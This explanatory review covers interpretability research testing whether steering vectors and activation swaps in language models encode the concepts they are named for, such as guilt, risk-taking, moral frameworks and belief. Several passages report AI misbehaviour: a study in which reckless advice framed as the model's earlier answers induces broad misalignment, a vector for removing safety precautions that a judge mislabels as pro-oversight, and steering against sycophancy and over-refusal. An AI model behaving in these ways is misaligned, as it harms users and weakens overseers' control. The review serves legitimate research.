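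Real pairs vary more than this, but a quarter of the shuffled vectors that Luo and colleagues made still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily lower the similarity, because a shuffled vector's component along the real direction shrinks together with its total length. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors steered better than the real vector, and all four had a similarity above 0.8 to it. Because of these near-copies, the real vector narrowly failed the comparison (an adjusted p-value of 0.016, against a threshold of 0.01).

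The average effect of shuffled vectors can hide this problem. About half of them point partly in the direction of the real vector and half point partly against it, so their effects largely cancel. Raj's shuffled vectors averaged close to zero, but some of them may still have steered quite well.

Beating shuffled vectors also doesn't show whether a vector encodes the concept or only cues that accompany it. If guilt stories contain more crime words, shuffling the labels breaks the link with crime words as thoroughly as the link with guilt, so a vector that encodes only crime words would pass. Kwon's test of recognition used random and shuffled controls, so it has the same limit. Ruling out crime words requires comparing the guilt vector with one built for crime words.

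### Risk-taking in questionnaires and in games

Kocielnik and colleagues built such cue vectors in their study of risk-taking. They made risk vectors in nine ways, drawing on four kinds of source: instructions to take or avoid risk in a named game, the model's own bold and cautious choices in that game, descriptions of people who take risks, and Big Five personality profiles that never mention risk. They added each vector at the same layers and strength while four models answered two questionnaires and, separately, played two games. In one game the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other it chooses how many times to pump a balloon. With each extra card or pump, the model can earn more but may lose everything.

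An effect counted only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors, in the intended direction. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour in the games | Answers to the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
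| Descriptions of risk-takers, or personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Only the instructions seemed to affect both. But one of them was to "flip as many cards as possible", which involves a large number as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore made twelve vectors for possible shortcuts, such as the wording of the task, large quantities, the answer format and a tendency to endorse questionnaire items. They then removed the components along these directions from each risk vector. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remainder stayed within the random range at every dose. Most of the loss came from removing the component for large quantities.

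Shortcuts thus explain much of the apparent exception, but not the gap between self-description and behaviour. That gap is clearer without shortcuts, because no family then reliably changes both.

The 32% is hard to interpret on its own. In both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so removing the direction for large quantities may also remove part of the risk-taking itself. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may express part of the intended strategy. A game in which the riskier choice is the smaller number, such as choosing how many cards to leave face down, would separate risk-taking from large quantities.

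Vectors from the model's own choices look much better by these standards. Their median effect on behaviour was 42 standard deviations of the random controls' effects, and 74% of it remained after the shortcuts were removed. But when Kocielnik and colleagues applied vectors from one game to the other, only 7% of the effect remained. A vector that makes a model turn over more cards but hardly changes how it pumps balloons is poorly described as "risk-taking", even if its effect far exceeds that of the random controls.

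The two kinds of vector can work against each other. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, both outcomes moved the same way in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-description vector, the outcomes moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, and someone who checked only the questionnaire would mislabel the effect of the steering.

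### A direction that tracked a condition but didn't control it

Cue vectors also changed the conclusion of a study of emergent misalignment, in which examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area make a model behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the advice as earlier answers raised the rate of misaligned replies to a broad set of other questions by 30 to 32 percentage points.

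Liu and colleagues then used only documents, and in some prompts told the model to continue in the style of the text. Misalignment was common only when the documents were harmful and the prompt included this instruction, in which case 54% of replies were misaligned. With harmful documents alone, the rate was at most 1.4%. With safe documents it was zero, with or without the instruction.

They looked for a direction for this combination in an open model, gpt-oss-20B. They took the change that the instruction made to the activations when the text was harmful, and subtracted the change it made when the text was safe:

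(harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral)

If attributes simply add, harmful content cancels within the first bracket and the instruction cancels between the two brackets, leaving only what is specific to the combination. On held-out questions and contexts, the resulting direction tracked the combination more strongly than any of 100 random directions, and a direction fitted on financial advice also worked for sports. The resulting direction was nearly orthogonal to separate directions for harmful content and for the instruction.

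This is a good result for a reading experiment, but steering didn't confirm it. Without steering, 20.3% of the model's replies to the financial prompts with the instruction were misaligned. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 12.5% at two smaller doses and to 18.8% at the largest. At the largest dose, random vectors gave rates between 6% and 22%, a vector for harmful content gave 6.2%, and one for style gave 18.8%. Adding the direction, which should have increased misalignment, reduced it to 9.4%.

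A researcher who subtracted the direction at one of the smaller doses and compared the result only with no steering could have reported that misalignment fell by more than a third. Liu and colleagues treat the direction as a correlate of the condition and make no causal claim.

The failure also doesn't show that the model ignores the combination. Liu and colleagues fitted the direction at the middle layer, which may be the wrong place to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes such a case in Gemma 2 2B. A small neural network could recover the answers to simple factual prompts from activations just past the middle of the model, with accuracy above 0.7, but adding vectors for those answers had an effect only in late layers.

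### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Cue vectors test only the alternatives that researchers have thought of. Comparing a vector with one for a rival concept covers more alternatives, because everything the two constructions have in common should affect both vectors. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires this comparison. A vector for Paris, for example, must raise the probability of its target relative to a control concept's target, the control concept's vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. A vector that only promotes the word "Paris" could still pass, so the test is more useful when the competing targets are more than words.

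Earlier attempts to steer moral reasoning left room for doubt about what the vectors encoded. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) made a vector from the difference between questions framed around a social rule and questions framed around outcomes. Adding it shifted the log odds of the verdict "acceptable" by an average of 1.7 in either direction, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random vectors. But on 32 newly worded questions, a keyword detector identified the framing 75% of the time, compared with 59% for a probe on the activations. Shi therefore claims only that the model is sensitive to the framing, not that it has internalised a style of moral reasoning.

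Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, reported fine control over whether models reason from utilitarianism or from deontology, the view that acts are right or wrong according to duties. One of their two main measures is which framework an answer mentions, and the other compares the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" at a fixed point in the reply. They chose which parts of the network to edit partly by how well those parts aligned with the output directions for these words. They report a supporting human evaluation, but because both main measures depend on the frameworks' names, an intervention that only made the word "utilitarian" more likely would score well on them.

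Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured whether an answer applies a framework and gave no credit for just naming it. Their frameworks are Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule the person is acting on, and act utilitarianism, which judges it by how much welfare would result. The two often lead to the same verdict, so an answer's reasons reveal more about which framework it applies than its verdict does. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both condemn deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce welfare overall.

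Xu and Sun gave moral dilemmas from two public collections to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each of 64 dilemmas, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt under two kinds of instruction. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and reasons, and the other kind named and defined one ethical framework, either Kantian or utilitarian. The differences between the activations gave a Kantian vector and a utilitarian vector. Xu and Sun made many such pairs, using the mean difference, a principal component and the weights of a classifier, and added the vectors while the models answered eight new dilemmas.

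Another language model scored every answer for both frameworks, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard that the answer used, its application to the situation, and its support for the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1 for each framework.

**Selectivity** is the change in the target framework's score minus the change in its competitor's score, with both changes measured from the unsteered answer. **Specificity** compares two vectors on the same score. For the Kantian framework, it is the Kantian score with the Kantian vector minus the Kantian score with the utilitarian vector.

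| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Comparing the Kantian vector only with no steering overstates its success. It raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.15, so specificity is only 0.05. Specificity is also 0.05 for the utilitarian framework. The selectivities of the two vectors are 0.10 and 0, which average 0.05. Average specificity and average selectivity are always equal because the unsteered scores cancel.

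If researchers find no significant difference between two vectors, the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the margin at 1/12, or about 0.083. One rubric point is worth 1/6 of the score, so the margin is half a point, the smallest gain they would call useful. They treat the vectors as practically equivalent if the upper 95% confidence bound on average specificity is below 1/12.

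Prompt instructions separated the frameworks almost completely, with selectivities of 0.74 to 0.98 across the three models. All 18 main steering configurations fell below the margin, and the largest upper bound was 0.05. Xu and Sun repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas, using one method at the higher of two doses. Over all 32 dilemmas, average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

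The paired Kantian and utilitarian vectors gave word-for-word identical answers in 19% to 59% of comparisons at the lower dose and in 5% to 31% at the higher one. These matches don't depend on a scoring model's biases. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of the matching answers differed from the unsteered ones, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of them were identical to the unsteered answer.

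The Qwen result exposes a weakness in the main experiment. The vectors may have seemed equivalent partly because they had so little effect, as in Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison. Even the higher dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length, which is the average length of the difference the instruction itself makes. In 14 of 15 cases that Xu and Sun examined, the two scores changed by less than 1/12 in total. The case for interchangeability therefore depends heavily on the vectors' geometry and on later experiments with larger doses.

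### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a part that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the vectors and d is half their difference. If the Kantian vector were (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector (4, −1), then s would be (4, 0) and d, the part that separates them, would be (0, 1). In that case d would hold 1/17 of each vector's squared length, or about 6%. Xu and Sun found a similar share in the real pairs, whose average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 leave 5% to 8% of the squared length for d.

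The shared part seems to represent mostly a request to apply some framework. It aligned well with the change produced by an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework, and less well with the change produced by adding a paragraph of unrelated text. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. It isn't purely ethical, since it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective. Using a neutral instruction as the contrast put the shared part into the vectors, as the algebra of the difference of means predicts.

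Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another and found that the cosine similarity between their vectors predicted the effect only modestly (a correlation of 0.29). Because similarity alone could not show what the vectors do, Xu and Sun added the shared part, s, by itself. It made answers more Kantian relative to utilitarian in all three models, by a seventh to a third of the separation that prompting achieved. A random vector of the same length also shifted answers this way, by about a tenth of that separation, and s clearly exceeded it only in OLMo. A utilitarian vector can thus push a model away from utilitarian reasoning, because it contains far more of s than of d.

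Xu and Sun also applied the method to optimistic and pessimistic tones, whose vectors were much less alike, with similarities of 0.2 to 0.5. At twice its natural length, each vector moved answers towards its own tone. Average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin, and scoring with a second model confirmed the result. At the same multiple, the framework vectors had specificities of 0.05 to 0.14. Only the OLMo pair reached the margin, but both of its vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, with an unacceptable loss of quality.

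The tone result shows that simple vectors can pass the competing-target test, so neither the method nor the margin guarantees failure. But passing doesn't show that the tone vectors encode an outlook. A vector that promotes words like "opportunity" and another that promotes words like "unfortunately" might also pass, because the two constructions differ in tone vocabulary.

If the part that the framework vectors share is the problem, steering with only the part that separates them should help. Later edits tested this. At its natural length, the separating direction recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as the framework vectors. At larger doses, it recovered a quarter to four tenths before quality fell too far, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length. The models therefore have a direction that partly controls which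 framework they apply, but the shared part obscures it in vectors built the usual way.

Steering at other layers changed little, and adding vectors at three layers together worked like a larger dose at one. In another test, Xu and Sun took the activation of the prompt's last token from a run with a framework instruction and copied it, at every layer, into a run without one. This reproduced the instructed model's predictions for the first token of its reply. But the full replies showed at most a tenth of the selectivity that prompting achieved, and copying from the Kantian and utilitarian runs often produced the same text. This is probably because later tokens could no longer attend to the original text, which also limited vectors taken from example sentences.

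The scores may be unreliable. The second scoring model put every configuration it checked in the same class as the first model did, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's (0.22 to 0.34), and no human raters checked either model's scores. This uncertainty affects the recovered fractions, but not the findings about identical answers and the vectors' similarity, which don't depend on the scores. In some cases, the edits along the separating direction recovered nothing under the second model's scores.

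### When a change in behaviour supports the name

Comparing a vector with a rival is useful only if the test measures an outcome on which they would differ. Luo and colleagues' vector against sycophancy is an example. It should make a model correct users who are wrong and continue to agree with those who are right. A vector for contradicting people would also make the model correct the mistaken users, so Luo and colleagues tested two models on 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and another where the user was right.

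The vectors helped both models when the user was wrong, under both methods of scoring the answers. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, however, they also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, as a vector for contradiction would. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed this pattern under both scoring methods, but in human ratings of its freely written replies, the vector increased corrections without a detectable loss when the user was right.

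Raj also tested the vectors on free writing, using a language model to rate replies from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 2.77, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.35. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08. The name "hallucination" therefore doesn't describe the vector's effect on what the model writes, even if it describes the effect on which option the model picks in multiple-choice questions.

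A vector's name can also be too narrow if the vector changes related behaviours. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) use "specificity" to mean the absence of such side effects, which is a different requirement from Xu and Sun's. Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce unnecessary refusals and unfaithful answers. Related behaviours stayed intact on standard tests, but not when the prompts came from a different distribution.

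A change in behaviour supports the name "guilt" only over the rival explanations that an experiment tests. Researchers could build guilt and fear vectors in the same way, add each while the model reads stories like the nurse's, and ask whether the nurse is to blame and whether the patient is in danger. If the guilt vector changed the answers about blame more than the fear vector did, and the fear vector changed the answers about danger more, general alarm could not explain both results. Anger or a vocabulary of accusation could still explain the answers about blame. An anger vector would test the first explanation, and the question about the length of a sentence would help test the second.

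## Steering and swapping experiments: blame, intention and belief in stories

Adding an anger vector can make a model's verdicts harsher, so a harsher verdict doesn't show that the added vector encodes guilt. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models towards anger while the models judged short stories about negligence and wrongdoing. In one story, a used-car salesman sells a car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The model rates how strongly it agrees that the salesman should be blamed, or that his punishment should be severe.

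### Anger steering and blame

Tak and colleagues made the vector with a probe that separates angry texts from neutral ones in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The comments weren't chosen for being about guilt, but adding the vector still led Qwen3 4B to recommend harsher punishment, as anger does in people.

Anger steering tended to raise both blame and punishment when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Without written reasoning, the increase could shrink, disappear or reverse, depending on the model. Tak and colleagues infer that steering interacts with the model's deliberation and does more than change the surface of its output.

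A vector that encoded only angry vocabulary could also raise blame, because steering can fill the model's reasoning with angry language, which the model then reads before it answers. Steering can affect the reasoning strongly. In one published transcript, Qwen3 8B was given a large dose of fear while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It broke off to write that it was shaking, and lost track of the question. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. If its blame ratings rose just as much, the angry text would be enough to explain the effect.

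The ratings also don't separate blame from a general tendency to agree. Tak and colleagues presented the answer options in both orders, but agreeing with either statement always meant a harsher verdict, so a vector that made the model agree more with anything would look like a vector for blame. A statement such as "Dave should be excused" would have tested this. The anger results give some reason to suspect such an effect. Anger steering often raised the amount of public assistance that models recommended for people in financial trouble, whereas angry people recommend less. Tak and colleagues suggest that the vector may mix anger with moral outrage or compassion, but a general push towards the top of the scale could also explain the increase.

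A vector that encoded only anger would change more than blame. Anger makes people more willing to gamble, and steering Qwen3 4B towards anger also shifted its choices between a lottery and a certain sum towards the lottery. A vector for Dave's guilt should not have this effect, so a gambling task would be a useful control for testing whether a vector encodes his guilt.

### Vectors made from changes of context

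Researchers can also build a vector from details that change a model's moral choice. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the description in one of three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the model's "family". Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

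For each kind of change, they computed a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B as the weighted difference of means between the altered dilemmas and the originals. They gave more weight to pairs in which the change had made the model more likely to break the rule, and zero weight to the rest. They tested the vectors on 32 held-out dilemmas, steering either the altered version or the original. The table shows how many percentage points each unit of dose added to the probability of breaking the rule.

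| Change to the dilemma | Steering the altered version | Steering the original |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Suffering described vividly | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Strangers replaced by family | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the vectors control the model's sensitivity to context, which is the difference between its answers to the two versions. But they steered only one version at a time and compared it with the unsteered original. The vectors affected both versions about equally, which suggests that adding the same vector to both would shrink the difference by 0.2 or 0.3 points per unit of dose, or practically no change. The vectors therefore look more like a general push towards breaking the rule.

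The weighting makes this likely because it favours pairs in which the model's answer changed, so the average contains the change of answer along with whatever caused it. This could also explain why weighted vectors steered better than unweighted ones, which Sauter and Schirmer attribute to less noise. A guilt vector built from pairs in which some detail changed the verdict would likewise contain the verdict, whether or not it contained the reason for it.

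### The nearest thing to a culpability vector

No published study seems to have built a vector for culpability and tested it on stories with and without crime words. The closest is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which looks for five of the facts that blame depends on: whether the person intended the act, acted freely, knew or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

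One of its stories involves an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway, and the soldier who takes part also knows. The model rates each man's blame and responsibility as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Since the story is the same for all three men, its vocabulary can't explain why one receives more blame than another, although their ranks might.

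The study trained a probe for each of the five facts on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth. To steer, it took a probe's weights, removed the part that overlapped with the weights of the other four, and added the result to the model's activations just before the model gave its rating. Random vectors and probes trained on shuffled labels served as controls. The probes could read some of the five facts from the activations, and steering changed the ratings in the directions psychological theory predicts.

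These results are encouraging, but the predictions are easy to satisfy. More intention, freedom, foreknowledge, control or duty should always mean more blame, so a direction that only made "high" more likely would pass all five tests. Removing the overlap between the probes should take out much of any direction they share, but perhaps not all of it. The probes also read the activation from which the model produces its rating, so a probe for foreknowledge may partly detect the rating.

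Asking about the facts directly would be more informative. If the foreknowledge vector works as labelled, adding it should change the answer to "Did the general know about the workers?" more than the answer to "Could the general have prevented the injuries?" We would not expect a vector for harsh verdicts to produce that pattern.

The missing test would vary culpability and crime words independently, and control for grammar. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) cites earlier work showing that people assign more blame when the language presents someone as an agent. "The nurse spilled the medicine" puts more blame on the nurse than "the medicine spilled", so a blame vector could easily pick up this difference in grammar.

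### What a character knows

To judge the nurse, a model must keep track of what the nurse knew separately from what was true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of the two in Mistral 7B, using stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

They trained probes on the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement about the milk was true. Far fewer could predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. The probes are unlikely to be relying on vocabulary, because no single word predicts the answer. "The pitcher contains oat milk" matches Noor's belief if she missed the swap and contradicts it if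 she saw it, while the reverse holds for almond milk. The model must therefore have combined at least two facts.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character had seen the change but only 33% when the character had missed it. Steering along a direction for "the character believes this" hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues then used a direction for false statements that the character believes. This raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both questions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. Random directions changed accuracy little.

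Adding the same vector to every story could produce this improvement even if the vector carries no information about what Noor saw. Suppose the log odds of answering "oat milk" are −1 if she missed the swap and −4 if she saw it, so that the model wrongly answers "almond milk" in the first case. Adding 2 in both cases gives +1 and −2, which makes both answers right. The model had already distinguished the two stories, and the vector only corrected its bias towards the actual contents of the pitcher. The results for DeepSeek 7B, the other model tested, fit this account. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, while the share of stories with both right rose only from 37% to 38%.

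Later work by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), suggests how a model connects a belief with the person who holds it. They used activation patching on stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, and found that the model stores markers for the character and the object together at the word for the object's state. When a question mentions that character and object, attention uses the markers to find that word. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also represents this relation and uses it to update the observer's belief. A single vector added to every story can't do this, because it doesn't specify whose belief to change.

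The label on a "think" vector can be misleading. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on stories in which someone moves an object while the main character is present or absent. The question either mentions a belief ("thinks the book is in the…") or implies one ("goes to get the book from the…"). In OLMo 2 13B, before any training to follow instructions, mentioning the belief raised accuracy on false beliefs from 54% to 94% but lowered it on true beliefs from 90% to 19%. The word "thinks" seems to have made the model more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken. The proposed explanation is that people often write "Alex thinks" when Alex is or might be wrong.

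Kouwenhoven and colleagues then computed a vector by subtracting OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations on the implicit questions from its activations on the explicit ones. Adding this vector to implicit questions raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. For each test story, they built the vector only from other stories, so it didn't contain the answer.

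Both questions in each pair follow the same story, so the character's knowledge should largely cancel out, although the paper describes the vector as a direction between knowledge states. That leaves the difference between explicit and implicit wording, and any expectation of error that comes with the word "thinks". The steering results fit this explanation, since a vector for what the character knows should have improved accuracy on both kinds of belief.

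### Swapping activations to remove a bias

Intention raises a similar problem, because people's judgements of intention depend partly on the outcome. In the Knobe effect, people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, even if the person acting knew about the effect and didn't care about it in either case. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests for this effect with 80 scenarios, half harmful and half helpful. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused their deaths.

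They compared models trained only to predict text with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning: harmful / helpful | After fine-tuning: harmful / helpful | Gap after fine-tuning | Smallest gap after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
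| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap was small in all three models before fine-tuning and large afterwards. For comparison, 22 people who judged 20 of the scenarios gave averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. In the larger Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuning raised the gap from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the gap among people.

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same scenario. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's, then let the fine-tuned model finish. They repeated this for every layer. The last column of the table shows the result for the layer where this worked best, which almost eliminated the gap. They conclude that the bias is localised in a specific set of layers and that patching a single layer can remove it.

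The swap changes more than "a single layer". The residual stream at layer 15 contains the output of every layer up to that point, so replacing it undoes the effect of fine-tuning on all of them. The result shows that the gap depends on something fine-tuning changed in those layers, but the change could be spread over 15 layers. Replacing only what one layer adds to the stream would test whether that layer is responsible.

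The swap also removed other effects of fine-tuning. In Llama, it reversed about 80% of fine-tuning's gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 7% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. In Mistral, it reversed 74% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The patched models still performed well overall, so the swap hadn't broken them. However, the paper gives only the gap between the two ratings after swapping, not the ratings themselves, and a model that rated every scenario 5 would also have a gap of zero.

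Raimondi and colleagues also compared average activations on harmful and helpful scenarios. These differed little in the original models but clearly in the middle and late layers after fine-tuning. The comparison used the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, so the difference may reflect the number the model was about to write. It may also reflect wording, since harmful scenarios contain words like "kill". A scenario about a gadget that kills malaria-carrying mosquitoes would help separate wording from harm, because it contains the word "kill" but describes a helpful side effect.

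### How a swap can mislead

Raimondi and colleagues replaced whole activations. Other experiments swap only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, in an attempt to transfer one property without changing the others. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) note in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that patching can produce convincing but misleading localisations. They cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that a partial swap can change behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

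Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is 2 in stories about a guilty nurse and 0 in stories about an innocent one, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both kinds of story, although raising it would make the model assign more blame. Neither number explains the model's verdicts, and copying either one from a guilty story into an innocent one would not change the verdict.

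Suppose we swap along the diagonal direction, which gives the two numbers equal weight. The guilty story is at (2, 0) and the innocent one at (0, 0), so copying the diagonal part moves the innocent story to (1, 1). Blame rises because the second number is now 1. The swap has used a difference in the first number, which the model ignores, to activate a pathway that neither story activates by itself. The result misleadingly suggests that the diagonal direction carries the model's judgement of guilt.

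Swapping the whole activation reveals the problem in this example, because it moves the innocent story to (2, 0) without changing blame. A partial swap that works better than a full one should therefore be treated with suspicion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how to recognise illusions and how often they occur, but the arithmetic above shows that illusions are possible. A successful partial swap therefore needs a check of this kind before anyone treats the direction as the model's own representation of guilt.

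### Machinery shared by moral and other verdicts

Swapping can also identify parts of a model that affect moral verdicts but aren't specific to morality. In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues found the ten attention heads that most affected the model's moral answers. They did this by copying each head's output between prompts, such as two versions of a phrase ending in "is morally". They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases. Some pairs differed morally, some differed by another standard such as prudence, manners or good reasoning, and some merely described things that were better or worse. Five people who didn't know the intended categories had checked the pairs.

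The "moral" heads were just as important for the other standards. The ratio of their share of all heads' effect on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other standards was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. The models did rely on these heads, since removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39% on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

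The heads also responded to 58 further pairs in which something good or bad happened to a person but there was no conduct to judge. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about non-moral standards of conduct. Parts of a model that help it classify the nurse's conduct as wrong may therefore also help it represent the patient's bad luck.

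Sparse autoencoder features that separated moral from neutral prompts fared worse, since most mainly detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. The models still distinguished morality from manners. When asked which kind of matter a phrase concerned, they favoured the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. Removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. Information specific to morality thus seems to contribute a little to a mostly general process of evaluation.

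Liga and colleagues also found a steering vector for that general process. In all 14 models, adding one direction at the last token changed moral, non-moral and purely descriptive judgements. Someone who tested it only on stories about theft or negligence could reasonably have called it a guilt vector. But a vector for culpability should change the judgement of the nurse and leave judgements of a rude remark, an ugly mural and an unlucky patient largely unchanged.

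## Describing a vector in words

The steering and swapping experiments could test only explanations that researchers had already thought of. Other methods turn a vector into words or whole texts without a list of candidate explanations, so they may reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

### The logit lens

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens. It skips the model's remaining layers and applies the output matrix, which normally converts the final activation into a score for every token, directly to the vector. If uₜ is the matrix's row for token t, then

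score(t) = uₜ · v

The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote most if later layers left it unchanged. Wang, Engels and colleagues obtained the word lists for their cautious and Tokyo vectors this way.

Suppose that the list for a guilt vector begins with "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". Either a vector for culpability or a vector for the vocabulary of guilt could produce this list. In a toy example, each activation has two numbers. The output matrix uses only the first, which raises the scores of those three words, and later layers use the second to determine who is to blame. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 3) give the same list, but only (2, 3) changes the model's judgments of blame. The vector (0, 3) also changes those judgments, but it gives every token a score of zero.

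A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to one another. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied a related method, the J-lens, to a vector for wanting to remove safety precautions to be more helpful. The top words included "freedom", "restrictions" and "efficiency". A language-model judge, given a summary of the list, labelled the vector as endorsing oversight, the opposite of its actual meaning.

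### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic replaced the word list with a short English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together, a verbalizer that describes an activation and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training repeats four steps:

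1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one where h was recorded, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
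4. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

These steps don't require readable English, so the two models could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers started both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

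The trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, meaning their squared error was 20% to 40% of the squared error from always predicting the average activation.

The descriptions also revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the text didn't state but a reader could infer. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

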